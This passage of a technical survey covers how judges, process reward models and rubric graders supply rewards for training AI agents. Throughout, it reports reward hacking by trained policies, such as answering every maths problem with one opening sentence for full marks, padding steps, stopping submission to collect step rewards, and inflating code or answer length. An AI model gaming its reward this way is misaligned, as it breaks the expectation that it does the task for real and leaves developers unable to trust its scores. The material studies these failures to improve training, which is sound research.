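GPT-5.5 compared successful and failed attempts at the same issue and explained the differences. The judge learned to imitate about 10,000 of these explanations, each covering one attempt. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 further attempts, receiving a reward of +1 when its verdict agreed with the tests and −1 otherwise. The judge's accuracy on held-out issues rose from 57% before training to 66% after imitation and 78% after reinforcement learning.

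About 66% of the held-out attempts had passed their tests, so a judge that accepted every attempt would have scored about 66%. The untrained model came close to doing this, and caught only 51 of 14,704 failures. After imitation, the judge caught 62% of failures but accepted only 67% of successes. Reinforcement learning raised the share of successes it accepted to 85%, while the share of failures it caught barely changed, at 64%.

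The finished judge therefore has a false positive rate of 36%. Its accuracy also varied across the three task collections, and on one it was 62%, below the 68% that accepting every patch would have given. Hu and Chong have not yet used the judge as a reward for training an agent. Because its labels come from tests, it can also learn to accept the kinds of broken patch that weak tests miss.

No test can automatically label a mathematical proof written in ordinary language as correct or incorrect. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier to find flaws in such proofs and added a second check, called meta-verification, to reduce the number of nonexistent flaws the verifier reported. As the proofs became harder to grade, the developers used more computation to verify each one and used the verifier's judgments as new labels for training it, without human annotation.

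#### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) deliberately rewards its judge for the verdict alone and leaves the reasoning unchecked. Several frontier models grade each sample response, and their median grade on each criterion becomes the label. The judge earns reward only for the parts of its output that a program can compare with the labels. This makes the reward easy to compute, but a judge can reach the right verdict through poor reasoning.

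*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) compared the reasons that model judges gave with those of human experts. In one case, a user had asked for advertisements within a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the response that the experts preferred. o3 found that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini cited the preferred response's label "Under 100 Characters" and its use of emoji, and gave none of the experts' four reasons. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' far less often.

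To train a better judge, Wang and colleagues multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons:

reward = verdict (1 or 0) × average precision of the reasons

Average precision is higher when the judge lists the experts' reasons early. For example, if the experts gave four reasons and the judge gives three, of which the first and third match, the share of correct reasons is 1/1 after the first and 2/3 after the third. Dividing the sum of these shares by the experts' four reasons gives an average precision of (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is 0 regardless of the reasons.

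The trained judge scored 87.1% on the benchmark RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, 3 and 7 points above judges rewarded only for their verdicts. It found 37% of the experts' reasons, up from 25%, so it still missed most of them. The method also requires experts to write down why they chose one response over the other.

### Grading with a reference answer

Judging is easier when a model can compare the work with a known correct answer, which researchers call reference-based judging. The judge receives the task, the attempt and the reference, whereas a reference-free judge has to work out from the task alone what a correct answer would be. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which judges scientific answers, prompts its model to compare the attempt's answer with the reference step by step and not to produce a new answer.

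Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, measured how much the reference helps. Their benchmark has 2,000 answers to reasoning problems, half of them correct, with labels from at least two human annotators. They prompted the same models to grade the answers with and without the reference:

| Judge | Accuracy with reference | Accuracy without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.80% | 80.15% |
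| Qwen3-32B | 95.80% | 78.90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00% | 74.40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 83.25% | 75.00% |

The smallest judge in the table did better with a reference answer than the largest did without one. For tasks with known answers, giving the judge the answer can therefore help more than using a bigger judge.

A hand-written rule can also compare answers, but in fewer forms. The rule-based checker that Yan and colleagues tested was right on 83.6% of numerical answers but only 8.6% of answers in words. The models made similar mistakes less often, though some rejected a correct set of values because it was in a different order, or an equivalent formula because it wasn't simplified.

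Written reasoning can help a verifier compare answers given in different forms. In an example from *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), the reference answer defined a sequence by a rule that builds each term from earlier ones, and the model's answer was a direct formula. A verifier without reasoning rejected the formula. One with reasoning calculated the first two terms, 3 and 9, found that they matched the reference, and accepted the formula.

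Some answers are hard to judge even with a reference. Yan and colleagues made a second set of 1,000 answers on which strong models had disagreed, and no judge they tested exceeded 73% accuracy. Because 709 of these answers were wrong, a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 70.9%.

For a coding agent, the reference is usually the original programmers' patch. A correct fix may change different files, so comparing the text of the two patches isn't enough. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that investigates the project. It reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it might break. A separate agent searches the code to answer each question, using tools that can read files but not run the program. The verifier then uses the answers to judge the new patch. Its score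 is calculated from the probabilities of two tokens, 1 and 0, as in the Yes-or-No formula.

The verifier was trained on investigations whose verdicts agreed with real test results. On attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, it reached an AUC of 81.0, meaning a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one about 81% of the time. The best open verifier in the comparison reached 66.7, and GPT-5.4, prompted as a judge, reached 75.9. An agent trained with the verifier as its reward solved 62.0% of the benchmark, close to the 62.4% solved by an agent trained with real tests.

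### Predicting a test report

Sun and colleagues gave their judge the unit tests as well as the reference patch, but did not run the tests. Their system, SWE-World, trains coding agents without building a container for every project. The agent really opens and edits files, but when it tries to run the program, a language model predicts the output. After the agent submits its patch, the judge, another model, predicts the test results and supplies the reward.

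This reward model reads the issue, the agent's patch, the reference patch and the test code. Some tests failed before the patch and should now pass, while others already passed and must still pass. The model reasons about how the patched program would behave and writes a simulated test report. It gives a reward of 1 if it predicts that every required test passes, and 0 otherwise. For the login bug, it would have to trace an empty password through the new code and predict whether the page rejects it.

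The training examples came from real test runs. A stronger model received the inputs and real result of each run and wrote reasoning that led from one to the other. An LLM judge discarded reasoning that was invalid or revealed the result. The reward model learned to produce the remaining reasoning, followed by the real report.

On held-out attempts, the 72-billion-parameter version agreed with the real tests 77.0% of the time, with a precision of 78.0% and a recall of 80.7%. These figures imply that it passed more than a quarter of the failing patches. The specialised training also gave it little advantage over GLM-4.7, a strong general-purpose model that agreed with the tests 76.8% of the time when prompted to do the same job.

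Written reasoning made a larger difference, raising the reward model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2% in a smaller comparison. When Sun and colleagues trained an agent against the version without reasoning, the agent soon began to exploit the reward model's errors. Training against a version with reasoning raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that a 32-billion-parameter agent solved from 52.0% to 55.0%. Using the reward model to choose the best of eight attempts raised it further, to 68.2%.

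This method saves the work of setting up projects so that their tests can run, which helps most with old or private software that is hard to install. But people or another model still have to write the tests, and training the reward model requires projects where those tests can run.

### The computing cost of a reasoning judge

A scalar reward model reads an attempt once and outputs a number, while a reasoning judge also has to generate text one token at a time. The judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained wrote about 500 tokens for a comparison and 300 to 400 for a single score. These lengths are modest, but the total grows quickly when many verdicts are averaged for each attempt. If a judge writes 400 tokens per verdict and gives 32 verdicts on each of eight attempts, it generates about 102,000 tokens for one task in one round of training. Yan and colleagues note that generating verdicts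 can take about as much computation as generating the attempts.

Reading an agent's record also takes a lot of computation. Hu and Chong discarded trajectories longer than 64,000 tokens, and some coding tasks produce records of millions of tokens. Training their judge by reinforcement learning took 533 hours on 128 processors, while the imitation stage took about 15 hours on 128 processors of an older model. Verifiers that investigate use more computation for each verdict. Every evaluation in *Dockerless* uses several searching agents, and Zeng and colleagues average more than one evaluation to steady the reward.

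Limiting the length of a judge's reasoning saves computation but can reduce accuracy. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a language model for Indian languages, describes a judge that scored 88.3 on JudgeBench. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the score fell to 83.7 because some responses ended before reaching a verdict. The report recommends testing a judge at the same token limit it will have during training.

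Smaller judges need less compute, but in tests by Yan and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored only 81.1% even with the reference answer, compared with 92.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues suggest lightweight verifiers or cascades for systems that must grade many attempts quickly. In a cascade, a fast check settles the easy cases and a slower judge grades the rest.

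## Do models that score each step help?

When a task is long, a single reward for the finished attempt has to cover many actions. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents on pass-or-fail rewards, and the trained agents took about 113 turns per issue. GRPO gives all of those turns the same advantage, so when an attempt fails, it penalizes even the search that found the right file.

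Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent to edit film trailers and had a language model label each turn of the untrained agent's attempts as good, neutral or bad. On three shorter kinds of task, 9% to 12% of turns were bad. On the longest kind, which averaged 87 turns, 36% were bad and only 17% were good. Training on the outcome alone raised scores by at least 0.15 on each of the shorter kinds, but by only 0.05 on the longest. Giving good and bad turns the same credit may explain part of that difference, although the longest task also required different skills.

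Groups in which every attempt fails are also common on hard tasks, and GRPO learns nothing from them. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight has a 0.95⁸, or about 66%, chance of containing no success. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) sampled answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a hard set of mathematics problems, and every answer failed on 79.2% of the problems. After one pass of GRPO training, the figure was still 77.5%.

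A process reward model (PRM) scores each step separately, so it could in principle distinguish useful turns from useless ones and rank attempts that all failed.

### Where the step labels came from

A PRM has to learn what a good step looks like, and the best-known early method was to train it on labels from people. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, Lightman and colleagues (2023) used 800,000 labels on individual steps of mathematics solutions. A reward model trained on these labels significantly outperformed one trained only on final answers.

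Math-Shepherd (2023) replaced the human labellers with sampling. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the method. A language model finishes a partial solution several times from a given step, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer is an estimate of how promising that step is. If two of eight continuations succeed, the estimate is 0.25. People still have to supply the correct final answer, but they don't have to read the steps.

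The standard error of this estimate from eight continuations is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 8), or about 0.15, so the true chance of success could easily be 10% or 40%. The estimate also measures how likely the model is to succeed after a step, rather than whether the step is correct, a distinction that Liu and colleagues draw in their survey. A correct step gets a low estimate if the model usually fails later, and a mistaken step gets a high one if the model usually recovers.

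Sampling also takes a lot of compute. An attempt of 40 steps needs 320 continuations, and for an agent, each must start from a copy of the environment as it was at the step being scored. A later method, OmegaPRM, uses binary search to find the first wrong step, which takes about six checks instead of 40.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested how well PRMs trained on different labels could find errors in solutions. PRMs trained on human labels did best, despite having the least data (264,000 examples). Those trained on labels from an LLM judge came second, with 860,000 examples. Those trained on labels from sampled continuations came last, despite having the most data.

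Developers have since moved away from both of the early methods. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's new attempts. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge that reasons about each step before scoring it. Developers training agents may not collect step labels at all. Zhao, Cao and Hu prompted a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to grade every turn and averaged three votes, so the standard for a good step was set by a prompt instead of labels.

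### Turning step scores into a reward

Suppose a PRM gives the five steps of an attempt the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The reward depends on how the developer combines them, and so does the benefit of padding the attempt with five harmless extra steps that each score 0.9:

| Rule | Reward for the five steps | Reward after padding |
|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
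| Product | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Sum | 3.7 | 8.2 |

The choice between using the last step's score and the lowest score should depend on what the scores mean. If each score estimates the chance of eventual success, the last one fits better because it already takes the earlier steps into account. A last score of 0.9 after a bad third step means that the agent has probably recovered. If each score measures whether that step is correct, the lowest fits better because a single error can ruin the solution.

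A policy in training also learns to exploit the rule for combining step scores. The usual rule is a sum, which credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained mathematics models with a process reward model (PRM) and found that the sum made training collapse almost immediately. Their PRM gave high scores to opening remarks about how to approach a problem and low scores to faulty calculations, so the policy learned to write the remarks and leave out the solution.

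Cheng and colleagues trained with a process reward model (PRM), which scores each reasoning step, but used the minimum of the step scores instead of their sum. Every step up to the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps receive nothing. With this rule, PRM training matched training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. Their best model also received checked-answer rewards for a tenth of the training, and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

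Scoring an attempt by its lowest-scoring step also leaves a loophole, because an attempt that consists of one empty remark contains no bad step. Cheng and colleagues saw policies shorten their answers to a single step, and changed the baseline in the update to prevent this.

Another way to remove the benefit of padding is to reward each step by how much it changes the score. If the attempt above starts at 0.5, its steps earn +0.4, 0, −0.7, +0.6 and +0.1. The total is 0.4, the final score minus the starting one. An extra step that leaves the score unchanged earns no reward, and an agent that breaks something and then repairs it gains nothing overall. Researchers call this potential-based shaping. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that it can supply intermediate rewards without changing which actions are best for the final outcome. *OASES* (2026) applies the idea to search agents and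 rewards each search by how much it improves the model's ability to answer the question.

### What happens when a PRM is the only reward

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on PRM scores alone and tracked whether its answers were right. They ran GRPO with two PRMs, one from the Skywork family and one from the Qwen family. The problems came from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition.

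With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The paper's headline result, rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines these two runs.

The policies exploited the two PRMs differently. The policy trained against the Qwen PRM, which used the minimum rule, answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This earned full marks because the sentence contains no error. The policy trained against the Skywork PRM, which used the last score, wrote elaborate but faulty solutions.

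Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions, without changing the mathematics, to measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style. On problems from the following year's competition, training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. The wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but with accuracy this low, it is hardly evidence of better reasoning.

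An ordinary robustness test would not have revealed this weakness. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded existing solutions that no policy had optimised, the scores from both families of PRMs barely changed. The PRMs were less reliable at detecting bad logic. Inserting a false assumption into a solution lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average, but lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.15. In a separate experiment, optimised strings of tokens greatly inflated one PRM's scores for flawed solutions but had little effect on the scores from two others.

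The training runs used only one small policy, which could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so its accuracy had little room to fall. A stronger policy might have found real solutions before it found ways to exploit the PRM. Still, the runs show that a PRM's score can approach its maximum while the policy learns nothing useful, which is a good reason to keep checking outcomes in some way.

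### Paying for steps only when the outcome is good

Agents have even more ways to pad an attempt, because they can always run another command. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, gave a coding agent small rewards for actions such as a correctly formatted tool call. The outcome reward was 10 for a patch that passed its tests, 0 for one that failed, −1 for an empty patch and −2 for never submitting. The small rewards were much easier to earn than the reward of 10. Within 100 training steps, the share of tasks on which the agent submitted its work fell from 47.6% to 1.4%.

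Sun, Li and colleagues then added a gate, so that the step rewards counted only if the outcome reward cleared a threshold. This prevented a collapse, and the submission rate rose to 93.8%. However, the agent still solved only 0.2% of the issues, the same as before training.

It is also unclear how much the step rewards contributed. In the paper's description, they count whenever the patch isn't empty, but in its formula they count only if the patch passes. If the formula is right, the agent almost never received a step reward, and the penalty for not submitting probably accounted for most of the effect.

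*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that one agent was earning more reward while its answers got worse, and that a gate stopped this. According to the guide, the gate works only if a reasonable share of attempts get through it. When nearly every attempt scores zero, the gate stays shut and the policy again has nothing to learn from.

Gates can also help train a judge. The judge in *OpenReward* (2025) looks up evidence before giving a verdict, and it earns a reward for tool use only when the verdict is right. The judge searched too much without this gate, and too little when only the verdict earned a reward.

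Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, use a softer rule that still distinguishes between failed attempts:

reward = (1 − γ) × s if the tests fail

reward = γ + (1 − γ) × s if the tests pass

Here s is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent worked, and γ is a constant between 0.5 and 1. A successful attempt always earns more than a failed one. If γ is 0.7, for example, a failed attempt with an excellent score of 0.9 earns 0.27, and a successful one with a poor score of 0.1 earns 0.73. Han and colleagues call their scorer a process reward model, but it gives the finished attempt a single score, based on criteria written for that issue.

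Compared with training on tests alone, this reward raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The larger model's gain is 12 issues out of 500. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue.

*VeriGate* uses the process reward model (PRM) only when every attempt in a group has failed. When some attempts succeed and others fail, the answer checker alone determines the update. Agrawal and colleagues report that the method improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

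The two kinds of gate address different problems. Rewarding steps only after a success stops the policy from collecting step rewards instead of finishing the task. Using the PRM only after a complete failure gives the policy something to learn from on hard problems, but those are where the PRM is least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that their PRM's scores matched correctness fairly well on an easier benchmark but much less well on harder ones, where it gave many correct solutions low scores. They have tested the method only on mathematics.

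Some developers use step signals only to reduce credit. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific agent, judges whether an attempt succeeded by its outcome. In a successful attempt, steps with definite faults, such as an invalid or repeated tool call, receive less credit. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) similarly penalises pointless steps and never rewards good ones, so the agent cannot earn extra reward just by adding steps.

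### Software agents: re-running the tests

The largest gain in a direct comparison on software came from a step reward with no learned model in it. Cui and colleagues run the task's tests after every edit and pay the agent for the change in this quantity:

progress = p − 0.1 × (1 if any working test broke) − 0.5 × b

Here p is the share of the originally failing tests that now pass, and b is the share of the originally passing tests that now fail. The reward is 0.2 times the change in progress. Suppose the login bug causes two tests to fail, and 100 other tests pass. An edit that fixes one of the two failing tests raises progress by 0.5 and earns 0.10. If the next edit breaks one of the 100 passing tests, progress falls by 0.105 and the agent loses 0.021. It regains that amount if it makes the test pass again.

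The agent also gets a small reward for finding and opening the relevant files, but only the first time. Part of each reward goes to the steps before it, since a good edit usually depends on an earlier search. The tests run in a second container while the agent keeps working, so they add only about two seconds to an attempt.

Cui and colleagues trained the same model with several kinds of reward:

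| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Turns per issue (Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| Outcome only, GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| Gated rules for tool calls | 57.9% | 34.1% | 107.4 |
| Score for the whole attempt, from *SWE-TRACE* | 60.5% | 36.6% | 117.3 |
| Cui and colleagues' method without progress rewards | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
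| Cui and colleagues' full method | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in the progress rewards. Adding these rewards raised the score by 4.4 points on the first benchmark and 4.6 on the second, and cut the number of turns by more than a quarter. Gated rules about tool calls made almost no difference, probably because a command can be well-formed without bringing the agent closer to fixing the bug.

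This method needs runnable tests and a list of the files that matter, which usually comes from the original programmers' fix. Errors in the tests also carry over to the progress rewards, so a wrong edit that passes a weak test earns those rewards too. But where good tests exist, running them more often seems to help more than asking a model to judge how the agent worked.

### Where step scores stop helping

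Trailer editing has nothing like a test suite to run after every turn, so Zhao, Cao and Hu used a language model to score the steps. They compared training on the outcome alone with two ways of adding the step scores. One kept the scores' weight fixed, and the other reduced it to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 updates.

| Training | All tasks | Longest tasks | Attempts cut off before finishing |
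|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Step scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Step scores, faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the agent kept inspecting footage and calling tools, actions the step judge gave high scores, until it ran out of turns. Its step rewards rose while its outcome scores fell. At selecting shots, it ended up worse than before training. When the step scores faded out, the agent still looked carefully but went back to finishing its work.

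Fading helped most on the longest tasks, where it improved results by 45% over using the outcome alone. On the other three kinds of task, its effect ranged from a slight loss to a 10% gain. The 45% figure comes from only 26 test tasks, which language models graded.

Search agents show a similar pattern on short tasks. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared outcome-only training with three methods of assigning credit to steps. Outcome-only training had the best average in three of five settings. One of the step-level methods rewarded each search for raising the probability the policy gave to the right answer. It almost matched outcome-only training on Qwen3-8B (49.1% against 49.5%) but fell well behind on an older base model (29.7% against 45.5%).

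Data quality mattered more than the choice of method. The document collection lacked the evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, and adding the missing documents improved results by two to six points. None of the methods used a trained process reward model (PRM), and the agents could make at most four tool calls, so there were few steps to divide credit among. Step rewards might help more in longer searches, but *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) points out that earlier work on step rewards for search agents, including one trained PRM, did not test them on questions that take dozens of searches.

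Web agents can also use PRMs outside training to choose between actions. A bad score can then lead to a poor choice, but it does not change the policy. *WebOperator* (2025) turns the user's request into a checklist and scores several possible actions against it before carrying one out. Liu and colleagues conclude that, in reasoning tasks, PRMs help more clearly with this kind of selection than with reinforcement learning.

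Some evidence supports using step rewards to train a wider range of agents. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds the average of several step judgments to the outcome reward. It cites earlier experiments in which this combination consistently beat outcome-only training on graphical interfaces, text games and coding.

Long tasks do not always need step scores. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter agent on outcomes alone, using just 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The agent topped the benchmark's leaderboard at the time. The training recipe was designed to produce both successes and failures on each task and to keep the policy from drifting too far. Step scores may therefore seem necessary partly because all the attempts in a group end the same way, a problem that better exploration can also fix.

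## Are written rubrics scored by a language model hand-made or learned?

Much of what people want from an agent, such as a web page, a research report or advice about a sore neck, has neither a test suite nor a single right answer. Developers often grade such work with a rubric. A person or a model writes the criteria, and a language model applies them. The reward is therefore partly written and partly learned, and either part can fail while the other works.

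### From a list of criteria to a reward

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, has a typical scoring rule. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or misleading content:

score = points for all criteria met, including penalties / total positive points

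A negative result counts as 0. The table applies the rule to an imagined answer to a HealthBench question from a person whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces three of the criteria, which are real, and the one in the third row is hypothetical.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to relieve the strain and improve posture | +9 | Yes | 9 |
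| Suggests texting less and calling more | +6 | No | 0 |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Does not advise seeing a professional if symptoms such as numbness develop | −5 | Yes | −5 |

The answer earns 9 of 20 points, or 0.45. Adding a sentence about numbness would remove the penalty and raise the score to 0.70. But if the judge wrongly decides that "take breaks from your phone" meets the second criterion, the original answer scores 0.75. The policy would therefore gain more reward from the judge's mistake (0.30) than from correcting a dangerous omission (0.25).

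In *Rubrics as Rewards*, an early study of rubrics as training rewards, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) set the weights by hand, with 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. They also tried having the judge read the whole list and give a single rating from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall, but the judge then decides how to weigh the criteria, and nobody can inspect that weighting.

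### Judging a web page without using it

Code that runs without errors can still produce an unreadable page or a button that does nothing. *The Verification Horizon* describes a rubric judge for web pages. The Qwen Team tested it on 671 tasks, using pages from eight models. Each task had a checklist of 25.9 items on average, and about 38% of the items concerned how the page functions. The judge scored each item from 0 to 10 using the source code and screenshots.

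The Qwen Team compared two judge models with human annotations:

| Judge | Rank correlation with people | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.81 | 40.4% to 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.91 | 34.2% to 36.1% |

The rank correlation compares two orderings of the eight models and equals 1 when the orderings are identical. A second correlation measure in the same results implies that the judges put 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did. Yet on individual comparisons, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time.

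Ties probably account for some of the disagreement, since coin flips would agree half of the time if every comparison had a winner. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), two experts compared 100 pairs of web pages without a rubric. They agreed 65% of the time when ties were possible and 91% when ties were left out. Even so, the single comparisons are a much weaker result than the ranking.

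Both results can be true because a ranking averages over hundreds of tasks. Suppose one model always makes the better page, and a judge picks that page only 55% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, there is still a more than 99% chance that it will pick the better model's page on most of 671 tasks.

GRPO doesn't benefit from that averaging within a group, and one policy's attempts at a task are often more alike than pages from different models. Random scoring errors slow learning but partly cancel over many updates. A consistent bias, such as one toward longer code, pushes every update in the same direction, and a grader can have such a bias even if it ranks finished models well.

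A developer who chose between the two judges by rank correlation would have picked the one that did worse on single comparisons. The difference in correlation is small, about one pair of models. The two judges' rankings were also closer to each other than to people's rankings, which suggests that the judges share some errors. Checking one Qwen judge with another may therefore miss them.

Scoring pages separately, as GRPO requires, is also harder than comparing them. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 agreed with expert preferences on 70.3% of pairs when it compared the two pages directly, and on 60.9% when it scored each page separately. Human judges reached 84.6% when they compared pages side by side.

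### A judge that operates the page

A screenshot cannot show whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad email address, so the static judge had to infer such behaviour from the code. When the Qwen Team trained policies against static judges, the policies wrote more and more styling and script code, which raised their scores. The team then built an interactive judge that uses the page in a browser. It works in three stages:

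1. A planner reads the task, the rubric and information about the page, such as its labelled buttons and the keys it responds to. It writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen, changes to the page and error messages.
3. A judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the rubric.

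For a booking page, the planner might choose a date in the past and press the button, and the judge then checks whether the page rejects the date. The planner writes the whole list of actions at once because a model that looked at the screen before every action would cost more to run and could compound its own mistakes. But the planner cannot change the list partway through, so if an unexpected pop-up covers the button, the remaining actions may fail even though the page works.

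Reinforcement learning with the interactive judge led to higher test scores than with the two static alternatives, and code length stayed stable. The Qwen Team attributes this to basing the reward on how the page behaves. But the judge still reads the source code, so the design reduces but doesn't eliminate the incentive to write more code.

The Qwen Team also generated four pages for each task and fine-tuned the model on the ones the judge selected. The model's score on a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. Repeating parts of the evaluation pipeline moved a model's rating by up to 30 points, so the 36-point gain is not far above the noise. The team did not do a matching run with a static judge, so some of the improvement may come from selection by any reasonable judge.

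*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of interaction on a judge's agreement with users, using 6,858 pairs of web applications on which real users had voted. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, agreement was 65.6% from code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot and 69.1% with a record of a model using the application. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, neither the screenshot nor the record made a statistically detectable difference.

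They then trained policies with two reward models, one that saw only code and one that saw only the record of the interaction. Hiding the code from the grader curbed padding, with code length growing 35.7% less than under the code-only reward. The build failure rate was also 7.2 points lower, and the pages were of comparable quality.

Letting a model operate the page freely has worked less well. The version that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 did no better than a plain model judge, because errors in planning and execution accumulated. *InterWebCoder* (2026) tested a newer browsing agent as a training reward. The agent took 214 seconds per sample, used about 40% of the training time and completed only 65.8% of its checks, so the developers went back to executable tests. *CogEvol* (2026), a system that generates interactive lessons, also uses a scripted probe to save time. Computing its rewards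 takes about 55 seconds for a training step with a batch of 64, while a general web agent would need at least five minutes per page.

### How policies exploit rubric rewards

A policy can exploit the judge's mistakes, or it can satisfy the criteria exactly and still do poor work. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then regraded the answers with the same rubrics.

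At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited the policy with satisfying. With the weak judge on medical questions, all three frontier models rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

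The stronger judge did not solve the second problem. Frontier models that used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

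Adding up points is itself a weakness. In the neck-pain example, good advice on texting can make up for a missing warning about numbness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on such sums. The model's score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which test whether the answer gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

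To fix this, the study groups related criteria and awards a group's points only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose we pair the posture advice with the warning (14 points) and the advice on texting with the question about duration (11 points). The example answer then scores 0 because each pair is incomplete. Adding the warning raises the score to 14/25, or 0.56, while adding more advice on other topics doesn't raise it.

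In training, grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length was not the main cause. The full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. It reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, and 35.0 on the ordinary rubrics.

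*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead made the reward harder to memorize by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. It removed the same criteria for every attempt in a group so that the scores remained comparable. Without this change, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Removing half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The scores still declined from their peaks, but by less.

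### Planting a bias and detecting its effects

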